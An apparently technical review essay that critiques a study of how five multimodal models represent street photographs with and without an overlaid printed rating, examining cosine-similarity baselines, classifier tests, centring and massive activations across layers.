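Gemma 3 is also one of the two models in which Shalankin finds fusion. Its similarity of 0.983 at L1 is almost the same as Jeong's 0.982 for unrelated sentences. The two figures come from different model sizes, layers and kinds of input, so the match may be a coincidence. But *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) does test the 4B version, comparing 1,000 random pairs of text tokens at each layer. Cosines were high through most layers of the Gemma 3 models and dropped sharply at the last. The Llama and Qwen models had clearly different curves. The early fusion in Gemma 3 could therefore reflect a high baseline, and settling this requires running unrelated images through the same model.

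A relative measure can work even where the absolute values are hard to interpret. Wybitul and colleagues compared the words "apple" and "orange" with photographs of both fruits in Gemma 3 4B. The cosines varied widely from layer to layer and sometimes fell below zero, but in the early and late layers each word was reliably closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. The relative measure fails in the speech model wav2vec2. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that the model's vectors from the same recording were about as similar as those from different recordings, so a high cosine between two parts of one recording is no evidence that they share a source.

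### Stricter definitions of "indistinguishable"

Two vectors with a cosine well above 0.95 can still differ in ways that matter. In Wagh and Singh's experiments, the final memory states of different sentences had an average cosine above 0.999, yet a small classifier trained on these states distinguished positive from negative sentences with 79% accuracy, though in a single run. Nearly all of each vector was the same for every sentence, and the classifier relied on the small part that differed.

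A stricter definition compares the effect of the text with that of a harmless edit. The researcher makes two variants of the clean image that differ only trivially, for example by a slight change in JPEG quality or a crop shift of a few pixels. Their cosine similarity at each layer, averaged over photographs, gives a ceiling v(ℓ). The clean and overlaid images count as indistinguishable at a layer if s(ℓ) is at least v(ℓ). A larger crop shift lowers the ceiling and makes the test easier to pass, so the researcher should choose the edit in advance and describe it.

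The other definition depends on whether a classifier can distinguish images with overlaid text from those without it. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general method. It labels the vectors from one group 0 and those from the other 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. It then trains a classifier on the training set and measures the classifier's accuracy on the test set. If the two groups come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%.

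The street photographs require two changes. All versions of a photograph must go into the same set, either training or test, or the classifier could benefit from having been trained on the same street. Each photograph should also contribute only one overlaid version. There are six for each clean image, so a classifier that always answered "overlaid" would otherwise be right 86% of the time.

Chance accuracy varies from one test set to another. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), it approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n) for n test examples. With 140 test photographs, which give 280 vectors, results between 44% and 56% are compatible with guessing. The two vectors from one photograph are not independent, so it is safer to find this range by swapping the labels at random within each pair, retraining, and repeating many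 times. *Source-Modality Monitoring* reports a similar check on a probe that separated image tokens from caption tokens. The probe scored 99.9% with the real labels and 49.1% with shuffled ones.

A result near 50% is weak evidence if the test is small. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) gives a formula for the number of test examples at which the confidence intervals for the classifier and for chance no longer overlap. The formula gives about 380 examples for a classifier with a true accuracy of 60%, and about 1,530 for one with a true accuracy of 55%. The larger number is slightly more than the 1,400 vectors that 700 photographs provide, even if every vector is tested once.

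The type of classifier matters too. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, proved that a simple linear classifier is close to the best possible test when two bell-shaped distributions differ only in their means. Hidden states may not be distributed that way. Training can also fail for technical reasons. When Wagh and Singh trained a classifier on the final memory states to judge whether sentences were grammatical, it gave all 1,043 test sentences the same label. Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before training makes such failures less likely.

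The two definitions can disagree because the cosine measures how far the text moves a vector, while the classifier depends on how consistent that movement is across images. Suppose the text shifts every vector by 1% of its length in one fixed direction, at right angles to the vector. The cosine is then 0.99995. If the vectors otherwise vary by only 0.1% of their length in that direction, a classifier can perfectly separate images with text from images without it. Shalankin's probes distinguish the six printed numbers in the deeper layers of all five models, so a classifier would almost certainly detect text there.

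| Result at a layer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paired similarity of at least 0.95 | The pooled vectors are, on average, roughly 18 degrees apart or less | Whether unrelated images are just as close |
| Paired similarity clearly above the baseline | The vector depends on which street the image shows | How much the text changes it |
| Paired similarity no lower than for harmless variants | The text moves the vector no further than a trivial edit does | Whether the movement is consistent enough to detect |
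| Classifier at chance | This type of classifier cannot detect the text with this much data | Whether another classifier could, or the same one without pooling |

A model that discarded the printed text could produce all four results, so none of them is evidence that the model has combined the text with the scene.

### A calibrated procedure

These measures fit into a single procedure:

1. Choose the pooling method, the harmless edit and the criterion for fusion before looking at any results.
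2. For each photograph, average the paired cosines of its six overlaid versions. The sample size is then 700 rather than 4,200, because six versions of one street are not independent observations.
3. Compute the baseline b(ℓ) and the ceiling v(ℓ) with the same pooling method.
4. Draw 700 photographs at random with replacement, recompute all three curves, and repeat at least 1,000 times. At each layer, the middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval. Leave out baseline pairs in which a photograph meets its own copy.
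5. Rescale the paired similarity as r(ℓ) = (s(ℓ) − b(ℓ)) / (v(ℓ) − b(ℓ)).
6. Train the classifier at each layer and report its accuracy with the range expected by chance.

The rescaled value is 0 when the clean and overlaid images are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 when they are as alike as two harmless variants. Rescaling can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model has a paired similarity of 0.983, a baseline of 0.970 and a ceiling of 0.999. Its rescaled value is 0.013/0.029, or 0.45. Another model has a paired similarity of 0.939, a baseline of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.99, which gives 0.339/0.39, or 0.87. (The baselines and ceilings are invented.) Only the first model's paired similarity passes the 0.95 threshold, but the second model comes much closer to treating the two images as the same. Where the baseline and ceiling nearly coincide, the ratio becomes unstable,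 and the researcher should report that cosine similarity cannot show whether the model treats the images as the same at that layer.

Shalankin gives confidence intervals for the probes' accuracy but not for the cosines. With 700 photographs, the intervals would probably be narrow. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.05 across photographs, the interval would extend about 0.004 either side of the average, and MiniCPM-V-4's shortfall of 0.011 would be too large for the choice of photographs to explain.

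However, a narrow interval does not replace a baseline. In one comparison at layer 8 of a Llama 3.2 model, *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.876 (interval 0.845 to 0.904). After centring, the cosine was 0.061 (interval −0.029 to 0.157, which includes zero).

The average can also hide differences between photographs. A paired similarity of 0.95 could come from cosines that are all near 0.95, or from nine pairs in ten at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.59. In the second case, the text would have little effect on most photographs and a large effect on a few. A histogram of the individual cosines at each layer would distinguish the two cases.

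## The profiles reported for five models

Shalankin's five fusion profiles fall into four types. Both Gemma models pass the 0.95 threshold within two layers, and the other three never reach it.

| Model | Fusion layer | Peak listed | Other values reported | Shalankin's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | L1 (0.983) | 0.999 at L15 | | instant fusion |
| Gemma 4 E4B | L2 (0.994) | 0.994 at L2 | | instant fusion |
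| MiniCPM-V-4 | none | 0.939 at L31 | −0.14 at L0 | gradual growth |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 0.933 at L1 | steady decline after L1 | near-fusion with divergence |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | none | 0.851 at L35 | 0.87 at L6, 0.099 at L7 | drop and recovery |

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these curves, so every number in the table comes from one paper. Two details in that paper conflict with other information.

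The peak listed for Qwen3-VL-4B, 0.851, is lower than the 0.87 that Shalankin reports for the model at L6. Perhaps Shalankin looked for the peak only after the drop, or the two numbers come from different runs. Neither value reaches 0.95, so the model has no fusion layer. But if 0.87 is right, the clean and overlaid images are most alike before the drop, and their similarity doesn't quite return to that level afterward.

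Shalankin also lists 36 layers for Gemma 3 4B, while Wybitul and colleagues give 34. The starting vectors account for only one of the two extra entries. If the other is also at the beginning of the list, then "L1" is still an input to the language model, and the "instant fusion" happened before the first layer ran.

### What a high similarity can mean

A high paired similarity could mean that the model integrated the text with the scene, that it discarded the text, or that the text's trace was small all along compared with everything else in the two vectors.

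A simple model helps to tell these apart. Suppose the two pooled vectors have a common part of length s. Each also has a part of its own, of length d, at right angles to the common part and to the other vector's own part. Their cosine is then

cos = s² / (s² + d²).

At the threshold of 0.95, the common part (s) is 4.4 times as long as each vector's own part (d). At Gemma 3's peak of 0.999, it is 32 times as long. The cosine rises if d shrinks, as it would if the model discarded the text. It also rises if s grows while d stays the same, in which case the model has lost nothing. Recording the length of the difference between the two vectors at each layer, along with the cosine, would show which of these happened.

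Integration fits a high similarity worst, even though the word "fusion" suggests it. The clean image has no text to integrate. If a model combined the printed 8 with the street into something like "a street that deserves a high score", the overlaid image's vector should move away from the clean one, and the similarity should fall. Integration and high similarity can go together only if the text changes the vector very little. Shalankin defines the fusion layer as a layer where shared visual content dominates, but in the discussion describes the Gemma models as having the earliest "cross-modal integration".

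Research on image encoders supports both of the other readings. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of images that CLIP, a widely used encoder, fails to distinguish. It used the same cutoff, collecting pairs with a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in a second encoder trained on images alone. The high CLIP cosine was a sign that CLIP had lost something that distinguished the images. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Most multimodal models of the time answered both questions about a pair correctly less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

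*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* found a case where CLIP's image encoder preserved a difference between images even though their CLIP vectors were nearly identical. The images came in pairs that differed in whether an object was on the left or the right. The two CLIP vectors in a pair had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, and CLIP could only guess which image was which. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model built on the same encoder, was right nearly 100% of the time. One likely reason is that LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch, while a CLIP vector summarises the whole image. Pooling hundreds of image tokens into one vector can hide a difference in the same way.

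Neither study involved printed sentences or the layers of a language model, so they cannot show which reading applies to Shalankin's curves. They do show that a cosine of 0.95, or even 0.99, is not enough to decide between the readings.

### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4: similar from the start

In the two Gemma models, the representations of the clean and overlaid images are nearly the same by L1 or L2. Their similarity then rises further in Gemma 3, to 0.999 at L15, while in Gemma 4 it never again exceeds its value at L2. Shalankin interprets this as visual information dominating these models' early representations, with text processing developing separately in later layers. The printed numbers still shift both models' ratings, so the text cannot have disappeared from the whole input.

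A simpler explanation is that the similarity comes from the vision encoder. After one layer, a hidden state is still the starting vector plus a single round of additions, so if Shalankin averaged over image tokens, the two averages were probably very similar before the language model did anything. Comparing L0 with L1 would test this. If Gemma 3's similarity is already about 0.98 at L0, the first layer contributed nothing to "fusion". Shalankin gives no L0 value for either Gemma model, but does credit their vision encoders with another early result, that the model's rating of a clean photograph can be predicted fairly well from L1.

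Wybitul and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma 3 has not discarded printed text at this depth. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its hidden states in Gemma 3 4B pointed in the same direction as those of a typed word, such as "Jupiter". Many of the resulting images contained legible writing that described the concept, even when they matched the hidden states at layer 1. So printed words can already move the image tokens towards the meaning of the corresponding typed words at the layer where Shalankin finds a similarity of 0.983.

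This is evidence for a small but meaningful trace, with some caveats. The researchers did not count how many images contained writing, and they gave most weight to the patches that best matched the word. They also first subtracted the hidden state of a grey image, which removes much of what all images share. Shalankin's measurement may have included both the unaffected patches and this shared part, either of which would make the trace look smaller.

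The peak at L15 also coincides with odd results for the same model in Wybitul and colleagues' experiments. Recognisable images were common at layers 1, 5 and 10 but became rare at layers 15 and 20, then partly returned for some categories at layers 25 and 30. In the test with fruit, the words "apple" and "orange" were both closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit between about layers 15 and 22. This still happened when the researchers replaced their weighted average over patches with a plain one, but it did not happen in InternVL 3 8B, another multimodal model. So L15 may be where the content of an image has least effect on the direction of Gemma 3's vectors, in which case almost any two images would have similar vectors there.

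Another feature of Gemma 4 might raise its similarity. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the E4B version uses per-layer embeddings, which are extra vectors looked up for each token at every layer. The lookup tables hold about 2.8 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. (The "4B" refers to the 4.5 billion parameters that the report counts as effective.) Each lookup needs a vocabulary entry, which image patches don't have. If all image tokens share one entry, each layer adds some of the same content to the representations of the clean and overlaid images, which raises their cosine similarity regardless of the overlaid text.

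### MiniCPM-V-4: a gradual rise

MiniCPM-V-4 starts at −0.14 and rises at every layer until it reaches 0.939 at L31. Shalankin describes this as gradual growth that approaches fusion but does not reach it. On this view, the model needs most of its layers to bring the overlaid image's representation close to that of the clean one.

The same curve could arise without the model doing anything to the text, if each vector's own part kept the same length and each layer added a little to the part common to both images. In the simple model above, the cosine reaches 0.939 when the common part is 3.9 times as long as each vector's own part, and it would cross the threshold if the common part grew by another 11%. This doesn't explain the slightly negative starting value, since the formula cannot go below zero, but that value is hard to explain on any account that uses raw averages.

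The common part may come from the task. Both runs end with the same request for a number between 0 and 10. If the pooled vector includes the last tokens of that request, the two runs could become more alike in the late layers simply because the model is preparing the same kind of answer. In that case, runs on photographs of different streets should also become more alike in those layers. If only the clean and overlaid versions of the same street converge, the explanation has to involve what the model retains about that street.

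### Qwen3.5-4B: close at first, then apart

The curve for Qwen3.5-4B peaks at 0.933 at L1 and then declines steadily. Shalankin suggests that the model's hidden states become increasingly "anchor-specific" in deeper layers, meaning that they depend more on the printed number.

A decline shows that the representations of the clean and overlaid images diverge, but not that the number causes the divergence. The layers receive inputs that already differ slightly, so what they add will usually differ too, and these differences can grow with depth. Overlaying a blank white box might produce the same curve. Comparing the "2/10" and "8/10" versions with each other would show how much of the decline depends on the number.

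Pooling could also contribute. If the pooled vector includes the tokens of the typed request, which start out identical in both runs, the similarity would tend to fall over the first layers in any model. This effect should be small if the image tokens greatly outnumber the typed ones.

Another possible explanation is a gate in the full-attention layers. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with and without such a gate, which scales attention's output up or down depending on the current input. In the model without a gate, very large values appeared at the sixth layer and persisted in the residual stream. With the gate, the outputs of the early layers stayed fairly small, and large values built up only gradually. If Qwen3.5 behaves the same way, the early representations of the two images may not share a component large enough to hide the difference between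 them. This would explain why its curve has no plateau near 1, even if it attends to the number no more than other models do.

### Qwen3-VL-4B: a sudden drop and a recovery

Qwen3-VL-4B has the strangest profile. Its similarity climbs to 0.87 at L6 (an angle of about 30 degrees between the two vectors), drops to 0.099 at L7 (84 degrees), and is back up to 0.851 by L35 (about 32 degrees).

Shalankin points out that L7 is also the breakthrough layer, the first at which a linear probe identifies the printed number with more than 95% accuracy, and calls the drop a "representation collapse at breakthrough". The phrase suggests that the representations of the two images separate when the model recognizes the text. "Collapse" is slightly misleading, because it is the similarity that collapses, and each vector may contain as much information as before.

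The other models make this explanation less convincing. In MiniCPM-V-4, similarity keeps rising through the breakthrough. Gemma 3 reaches its breakthrough at L12 and its highest similarity three layers later. A model can therefore make the number readable without lowering the similarity between the two images. Shalankin's interpretation also doesn't explain the recovery. If similarity falls because the model has read the text, it is unclear why it should rise again while the text still affects the rating.

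In the simple model, a drop from 0.87 to 0.099 means that the common part becomes 7.8 times shorter relative to the differing part. Layer 7 must either cancel most of what the two vectors share or add something very large that differs between them. This seems a large effect for a short sentence in a white box, especially when the box covers only 4% of the picture.

The drop may come from a massive activation that first appears at this depth, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activation in the text model Qwen3-4B to a single layer. The additional visual features that Qwen3-VL receives are a less likely cause, because they enter at the first three layers and three more layers pass before the drop. They could still have affected the rise before it.

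If L7 adds a large vector that later layers cancel, that would explain the recovery. The residual stream is a sum, so removing the vector would bring the two images back to roughly where they were, and 0.851 is close to 0.87. The lengths of the residual-stream vectors would help to check this. If they increase sharply at L7 and decrease before L35, a temporary addition is more likely. If they hardly change at L7, the layer has more likely cancelled something the two images had in common.

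### Does the attention design explain the differences?

Shalankin proposes that models begin to read text at different depths mainly because their attention works differently. The five models are roughly similar in size, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the specific claims about attention are harder to defend.

Shalankin claims that Gemma 4 can identify the number early because its hybrid attention mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers. Its breakthrough comes at L6, and Shalankin notes that the full-attention layers are at L6, L12 and so on. But Gemma 3, which Shalankin lists as a full-attention model, has the same hybrid design. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* lists Gemma 3's full-attention layers as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. If a full-attention layer at L6 were enough for an early breakthrough, Gemma 3's breakthrough should also come at L6, but it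 comes at L12.

Hybrid attention does not explain instant fusion either. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says the pattern starts with a sliding-window layer, and Gemma 4 follows the same one. Both models therefore pass 0.95 before their first full-attention layer.

Shalankin attributes Qwen3.5's profile to its Gated DeltaNet layers, which store earlier input in a fixed-size memory. He suggests that these layers may pass on discrete symbols such as digits efficiently while delaying the model's representation of visual quality. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested what each kind of layer contributes in Qwen3.5 and another hybrid, Falcon-H1, and found almost the opposite.

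The researchers gave each model a context, such as a small dictionary of keys and values, and saved what each of the two kinds of layer had stored. Then they asked a question while keeping only one of the two stores. With only the attention layers' store, the two models kept between 64 and 98% of their usual accuracy at retrieving exact items. With only the fixed-size memory, accuracy fell to zero, even for short dictionaries and lists. The fixed-size memory did affect how the models responded. When the context included an instruction to answer in French, the models mostly followed it with only this memory, and almost never with only the attention layers' store.

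Deleting one store puts the model in an unnatural state, so the researchers also combined the attention store from one context with the memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first context in the language requested in the second. The results are therefore unlikely to merely reflect a damaged model.

When the fixed-size memory worked alone, it also confused related items. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the model tended to misidentify "sleep" as a listed word. Such a memory seems poorly suited to distinguishing an 8 from a 6. The breakthrough in Qwen3.5 also fits the attention account because it occurs at L8, a full-attention layer.

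These experiments used typed text, and they show which store the model relies on for an answer, not everything each store contains. A printed number may also affect a rating without exact recall, since a vague impression of "a high score" could be enough to raise the rating, and the fixed-size memory might well carry that impression. Repeating the experiment with an overlaid photograph as the context would test this. Removing one kind of layer would not test it, because the model needs both kinds to work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the Gated DeltaNet layers increases perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers increases it about 82-fold.

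### Too many differences for five models

A better theory of attention would still be hard to test on these five models because they differ in many other ways. Gemma 3 has a vision encoder with 417 million parameters and resizes every photograph to a square of the same size. Gemma 4 E4B has a different encoder with 150 million parameters and keeps the photograph's proportions. The Alibaba and MiniCPM models have other encoders, numbers of image tokens and training data. Qwen3-VL-4B was the "Thinking" version, which had extra training to reason before answering.

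The two Gemma models share more than their attention pattern. In both, each layer normalises both its input and the contribution it adds to the residual stream. Both kept the vision encoder frozen while the language model was trained. They may also divide Shalankin's photographs into the same grid. Under the resizing rule in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, a square photograph of 2,048 pixels becomes 16 by 16 image tokens at the setting that allows up to 280, as in Gemma 3. Any of these features could explain why the Gemma models differ from the other three, and one curve per model is not enough to tell which does.

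Comparisons within a model family would narrow this down:

- **Number of image tokens.** Gemma 4 E4B has five resolution settings, which would turn each street photograph into anything from 64 to 1,089 tokens. The weights stay the same, so a change in the curve would have to come from the resolution or the token count.
- **Vision encoder.** The 12B version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It converts each square of 48 by 48 pixels directly into an image token, so a patch of sky cannot contain any trace of the printed sentence at the input. If this model also shows instant fusion, a vision encoder is not necessary for it. The 12B version is larger than E4B and lacks per-layer embeddings, though, so a different result would be harder to interpret.
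- **Training.** Qwen3-VL-4B also comes in an ordinary instruction-following version. If the drop at L7 appears in both, the extra training in reasoning did not cause it.

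## How shared directions and massive activations shape the curves

Two properties of hidden states can raise or lower paired similarity even if the model handles the printed text identically at every layer. One is a component that nearly all inputs share at a given layer. The other is massive activations, which are values on one or a few channels that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Either could produce some of the features of the curves that Shalankin attributes to fusion.

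### The shared component

Let r be the length of each vector's own part divided by the length of the part the two vectors share. The earlier cosine formula then becomes 1/(1 + r²), which exceeds 0.95 when r is below about 0.23.

The clean and overlaid photographs can have two things in common: the street they show, and whatever the model adds to every input at that layer. Only the first depends on the photographs. To separate them, let g be the length of the part common to all inputs, u the length of the part that belongs to the street, and d the length of each version's own part. If all these parts are at right angles, then

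paired similarity = (g² + u²) / (g² + u² + d²)

similarity of unrelated photographs = g² / (g² + u² + d²).

Now suppose that u and d both stay at 1 through the whole network while g grows.

| g | Paired similarity | Unrelated photographs | Paired similarity without the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

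The curve for this model would rise gradually and cross the threshold when g reached 4.2. The model would then count as having a fusion layer, although the street's part and the text's part had not changed.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares the average image token with the average text token at each layer of a 743-billion-parameter system built around a frozen language model. The cosine between them is 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. Yet a plot of the individual last-layer tokens along their main directions of variation still shows two largely separate groups, with some overlap. Such plots normally subtract the average of all the tokens first, which removes the shared component that dominates the cosine. The paper compares images with typed text, and its curve is based on only 18 photographs, but clean and overlaid images can also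 have a high cosine while remaining largely separate.

### Centring

The usual remedy is to subtract an estimate of the shared component before computing the cosine. For words, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 100 varied words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge", and subtracted the result from each word's vector. For images, they subtracted the average patch vector of a plain grey picture. If image tokens are pooled by averaging, subtracting the baseline before or after pooling gives the same result.

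For the street photographs, using a grey picture as the baseline removes only what an empty image has in common with a street scene. Using an average over many clean street photographs also removes what most streets share, such as a road and a horizon, and leaves what distinguishes one street from another. Including overlaid photographs in that average would also remove part of the text's contribution. The safest baseline is therefore an average over clean photographs only, preferably ones that are not in the comparison.

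In the simple model above, centring gives a cosine of u²/(u² + d²). The same number follows from the uncentred cosines. If s is the paired similarity and b the similarity of unrelated photographs, then

(s − b)/(1 − b) = u²/(u² + d²).

This is the rescaled value from the calibrated procedure, with a ceiling of 1. A reader can therefore estimate the centred similarity from a published curve and a baseline, without the hidden states. For g = 10, the calculation is (0.990 − 0.980)/(1 − 0.980) = 0.5. The parts of real vectors are not exactly at right angles, so the estimate will be somewhat off. It also becomes very sensitive to rounding when b is close to 1.

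### How large is the shared component in Gemma 3?

The formula 1/(1 + r²) converts Jeong's figures for unrelated sentences into relative lengths. In Mistral 7B, where the average cosine was 0.491, the part specific to a sentence is about as long as the part all sentences share. In Gemma 3 1B, the specific part is only 14% as long as the shared part after instruction training, and about 5% as long before. Two sentences in the instruction-trained model therefore easily pass the 0.95 threshold, regardless of their content.

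Nobody appears to have published the corresponding number for images in the 4B version, which Shalankin tested. It may well be lower, since larger models tended to have lower similarity between unrelated sentences across Jeong's twelve models (a rank correlation of −0.88). But Gemma 3 1B was both the smallest model and the only size of Gemma tested, so the effects of size and family are hard to separate.

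Two studies provide indirect evidence about the 4B version. Meyer and Buys found that random text tokens have high cosines through most of its layers. Gahtan and colleagues found that their odd result for Gemma 3 12B disappeared when they scaled all tokens to the same length, and also when they used only the second token or removed the one or three directions along which the pooled vectors varied most. The 4B version's result started close to the theoretical reference value and also moved under such checks. Averages over tokens in this family therefore depend heavily on a few long vectors or dominant directions, at least for typed text. Models with random weights or very little training did not show the anomaly, which suggests that it develops during longer training.

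If unrelated street photographs in Gemma 3 4B had a cosine of 0.982 at every layer, the figure for sentences in the 1B version, the reported 0.983 at L1 would correspond to a centred similarity of about 0.06, and the 0.999 at L15 to about 0.94. There would be no "instant fusion", and even the peak would fall just short of the threshold. The published curve is also consistent with a baseline of 0.90, which would give centred similarities of 0.83 and 0.99.

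### The middle layers of Gemma 3

The 0.999 peak at L15 falls at the edge of the range, about layers 15 to 22, where Wybitul and colleagues found the words "apple" and "orange" closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. (Shalankin's two extra layers make this match uncertain by about a layer.) Wybitul and colleagues had already centred both the words and the images, so their result shows that even centred cosines between words and pictures no longer reflect what the pictures show in this model's middle layers. It does not measure the shared component, which centring had already subtracted.

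The anomaly may arise because the grey picture was too poor a baseline. Natural photographs may share a large component that a grey square and white noise both lack. Subtracting the grey picture's vector would not remove this component, and if it pointed away from the vectors for words, noise would come out closer to "apple" than a photograph of an apple does. The same component would raise the cosine between any two street photographs, including a clean and an overlaid one. An easy test would be to compute the cosine between centred photographs of apples and oranges at layer 15, then subtract an average over natural photographs instead of the grey picture's vector and see whether the anomaly goes away.

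Wybitul and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the middle layers may hold more abstract information, far from both the input and the words the model is about to produce. If so, the comparison between words and images fails for reasons that have little to do with how similar two images are. Either way, the coincidence at L15 justifies measuring the baseline there but cannot replace the measurement.

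### How one layer writes a massive activation

A shared component is usually spread over many channels, whereas a massive activation, or spike, concentrates most of a vector's length in one or a few. In the models discussed here, the spike appears in a single layer and then stays in the residual stream, because later layers only add to the stream.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces the process in Qwen3-4B, a text-only model. Through the first six layers, the first token of the input has values of ordinary size. At layer 7, the normalisation step before the feed-forward network multiplies each channel by a learned weight. The first token's values are concentrated on channels with large weights, so it comes out much larger than the other tokens. The feed-forward network amplifies it further, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The first token's vector then keeps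 nearly the same length through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, so it consists almost entirely of the shared component.

The amplification is so steep because the feed-forward network computes two versions of its input and multiplies them together. Ngnawé and colleagues describe a trigger direction for each such layer, and the value written on the spike channel grows roughly with the square of a token's alignment with it:

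value written ≈ M c²,

where c is the cosine between the token's vector and the trigger direction, and M is the most the layer can write. In the seventeenth layer of Qwen3-4B, M is 37,895. A token with a cosine of 0.40 should receive about 6,100, and one with a cosine of 0.02 only about 15. The spiking image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B, which is built on Qwen3-4B, have a median cosine of 0.40 at that point, and the layer typically writes 6,736 on them.

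The first token triggers a different layer because it can attend only to itself, so the early layers push it in much the same direction, largely regardless of its meaning. Ngnawé and colleagues placed each of the 151,936 entries in Qwen3-VL-4B's vocabulary at the first position, and all but 21 produced a spike. One exception is the marker that opens a chat turn, so in a chat prompt the spike appears on the second token.

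### Spikes on image tokens

In some models, image tokens can also develop spikes, on the same channels as the text spike. Ngnawé and colleagues examined 25 multimodal models with 300 everyday photographs each. They counted an image as spiking if one of its tokens had a value with a magnitude of at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. Ten models had such spikes, and the largest ratio in each was at least 5,278. The other fifteen had none, and their ratios never exceeded 877.

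Shalankin compared the hidden states of five models. The study covered only one of them, Qwen3-VL-4B, which had spikes on 75.3% of the photographs. The spike rate depends on more than the underlying language model, since InternVL3.5-4B also uses Qwen3-4B and had spikes on only 16.3%.

A small change to a photograph can create or remove a spike, which matters for paired similarity. Ngnawé and colleagues tested six ordinary corruptions, including noise, blur, heavy JPEG compression and higher brightness, on the ten spiking models. In 12,000 comparisons between a clean and a corrupted input, the corruption created a spike 3,152 times (26%) and removed one 476 times (4%). The models' yes-or-no answers mostly stayed the same, so a photograph and its altered copy can differ by an enormous value inside the model and still lead to the same answer.

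None of the six corruptions was printed text, but a text box might well have a similar effect. In nine of the ten models, the token that later spiked was among the tenth of image tokens least similar to the rest of the image in 43 to 97% of images with a spike, compared with 10% by chance. The tokens of a bright white box in a street scene could easily belong to that tenth.

The spike channel adds to the shared component even without a spike. In the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, 87% of image tokens had a value on this channel at least 20 times the token's root-mean-square value. The model has 2,560 channels, so this one accounts for at least 400/2,560, or about 16%, of such a token's squared length. If two such tokens have the same sign on this channel, it alone adds about 0.16 or more to their cosine, whatever the tokens depict.

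### What a spike does to the cosine

Suppose that the clean and overlaid images have identical pooled vectors of length 1, and that a spike of length 10 is added to one of them on a channel where both were zero. The dot product is still 1, but one vector now has length √101, so

cos = 1/√101 = 0.0995.

If both vectors have the spike, the cosine is 1, and it would still be 100/101, or about 0.99, if their remaining parts were at right angles. A spike can therefore make unrelated vectors look nearly identical when both images have it, or hide a close match when only one does.

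Whether a spike can be ten times as long as the rest of a pooled vector depends on the pooling. In an average over n tokens, a spike on one of them shrinks by a factor of n. Take the typical image spike in Qwen3-VL-4B, 6,736, and assume that the rest of the average has a length of 10. (Individual image tokens enter this language model with a length of about 39, and their average is shorter because they partly cancel.)

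| Image tokens averaged | Spike in the average | Cosine if only one image has it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26 | 0.36 |
| 1,024 | 6.6 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

At full resolution, a street photograph of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels probably becomes 4,096 tokens in this model, so a single spike would hardly affect the average. If the software first shrank the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, there would be far fewer tokens, and the same spike would ruin the comparison. Researchers using different resolution settings could therefore get very different curves from the same model and photographs.

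### Could a spike explain the drop at L7?

In Shalankin's results for Qwen3-VL-4B, paired similarity falls from 0.87 at L6 to 0.099 at L7. The toy example gives almost the same value as L7, but this is a coincidence because its factor of ten was arbitrary. If the rest of the two vectors stayed as similar as at L6, a spike in one of them would have to be 8.7 times as long as the rest of that vector to produce this drop.

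The layer fits very well. Ngnawé and colleagues, who number layers from 0, find that layer 6 of Qwen3-VL-4B raises the text spike from 12 to 11,072. The output of that layer is L7 in Shalankin's numbering. It also matches the layer 7 that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports for the text-only model, if that paper counts from 1. Shalankin used the "Thinking" version, but further training rarely changes this mechanism much. For example, the trigger direction for image spikes hardly differs between Qwen3-4B and the two multimodal models built on it.

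However, the spike at this layer is on the second token, which comes before the image in a normal chat prompt, so its hidden state is the same in both runs. If the pooled vector includes that token, the spike should make the two images look more alike, and the curve should jump up at L7. If the pooled vector leaves it out, the spike should not affect the curve. For the spike to appear in only one run, the two runs would have to use different prompt formats, and Shalankin doesn't mention any difference.

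The spikes on image tokens could differ between the runs, but they come too late. In Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 16 in Ngnawé and colleagues' numbering, which would be L17 in Shalankin's, produced them in every image that had spikes. Right after the text spike appears, the largest spike-channel value on any image token is typically 8.

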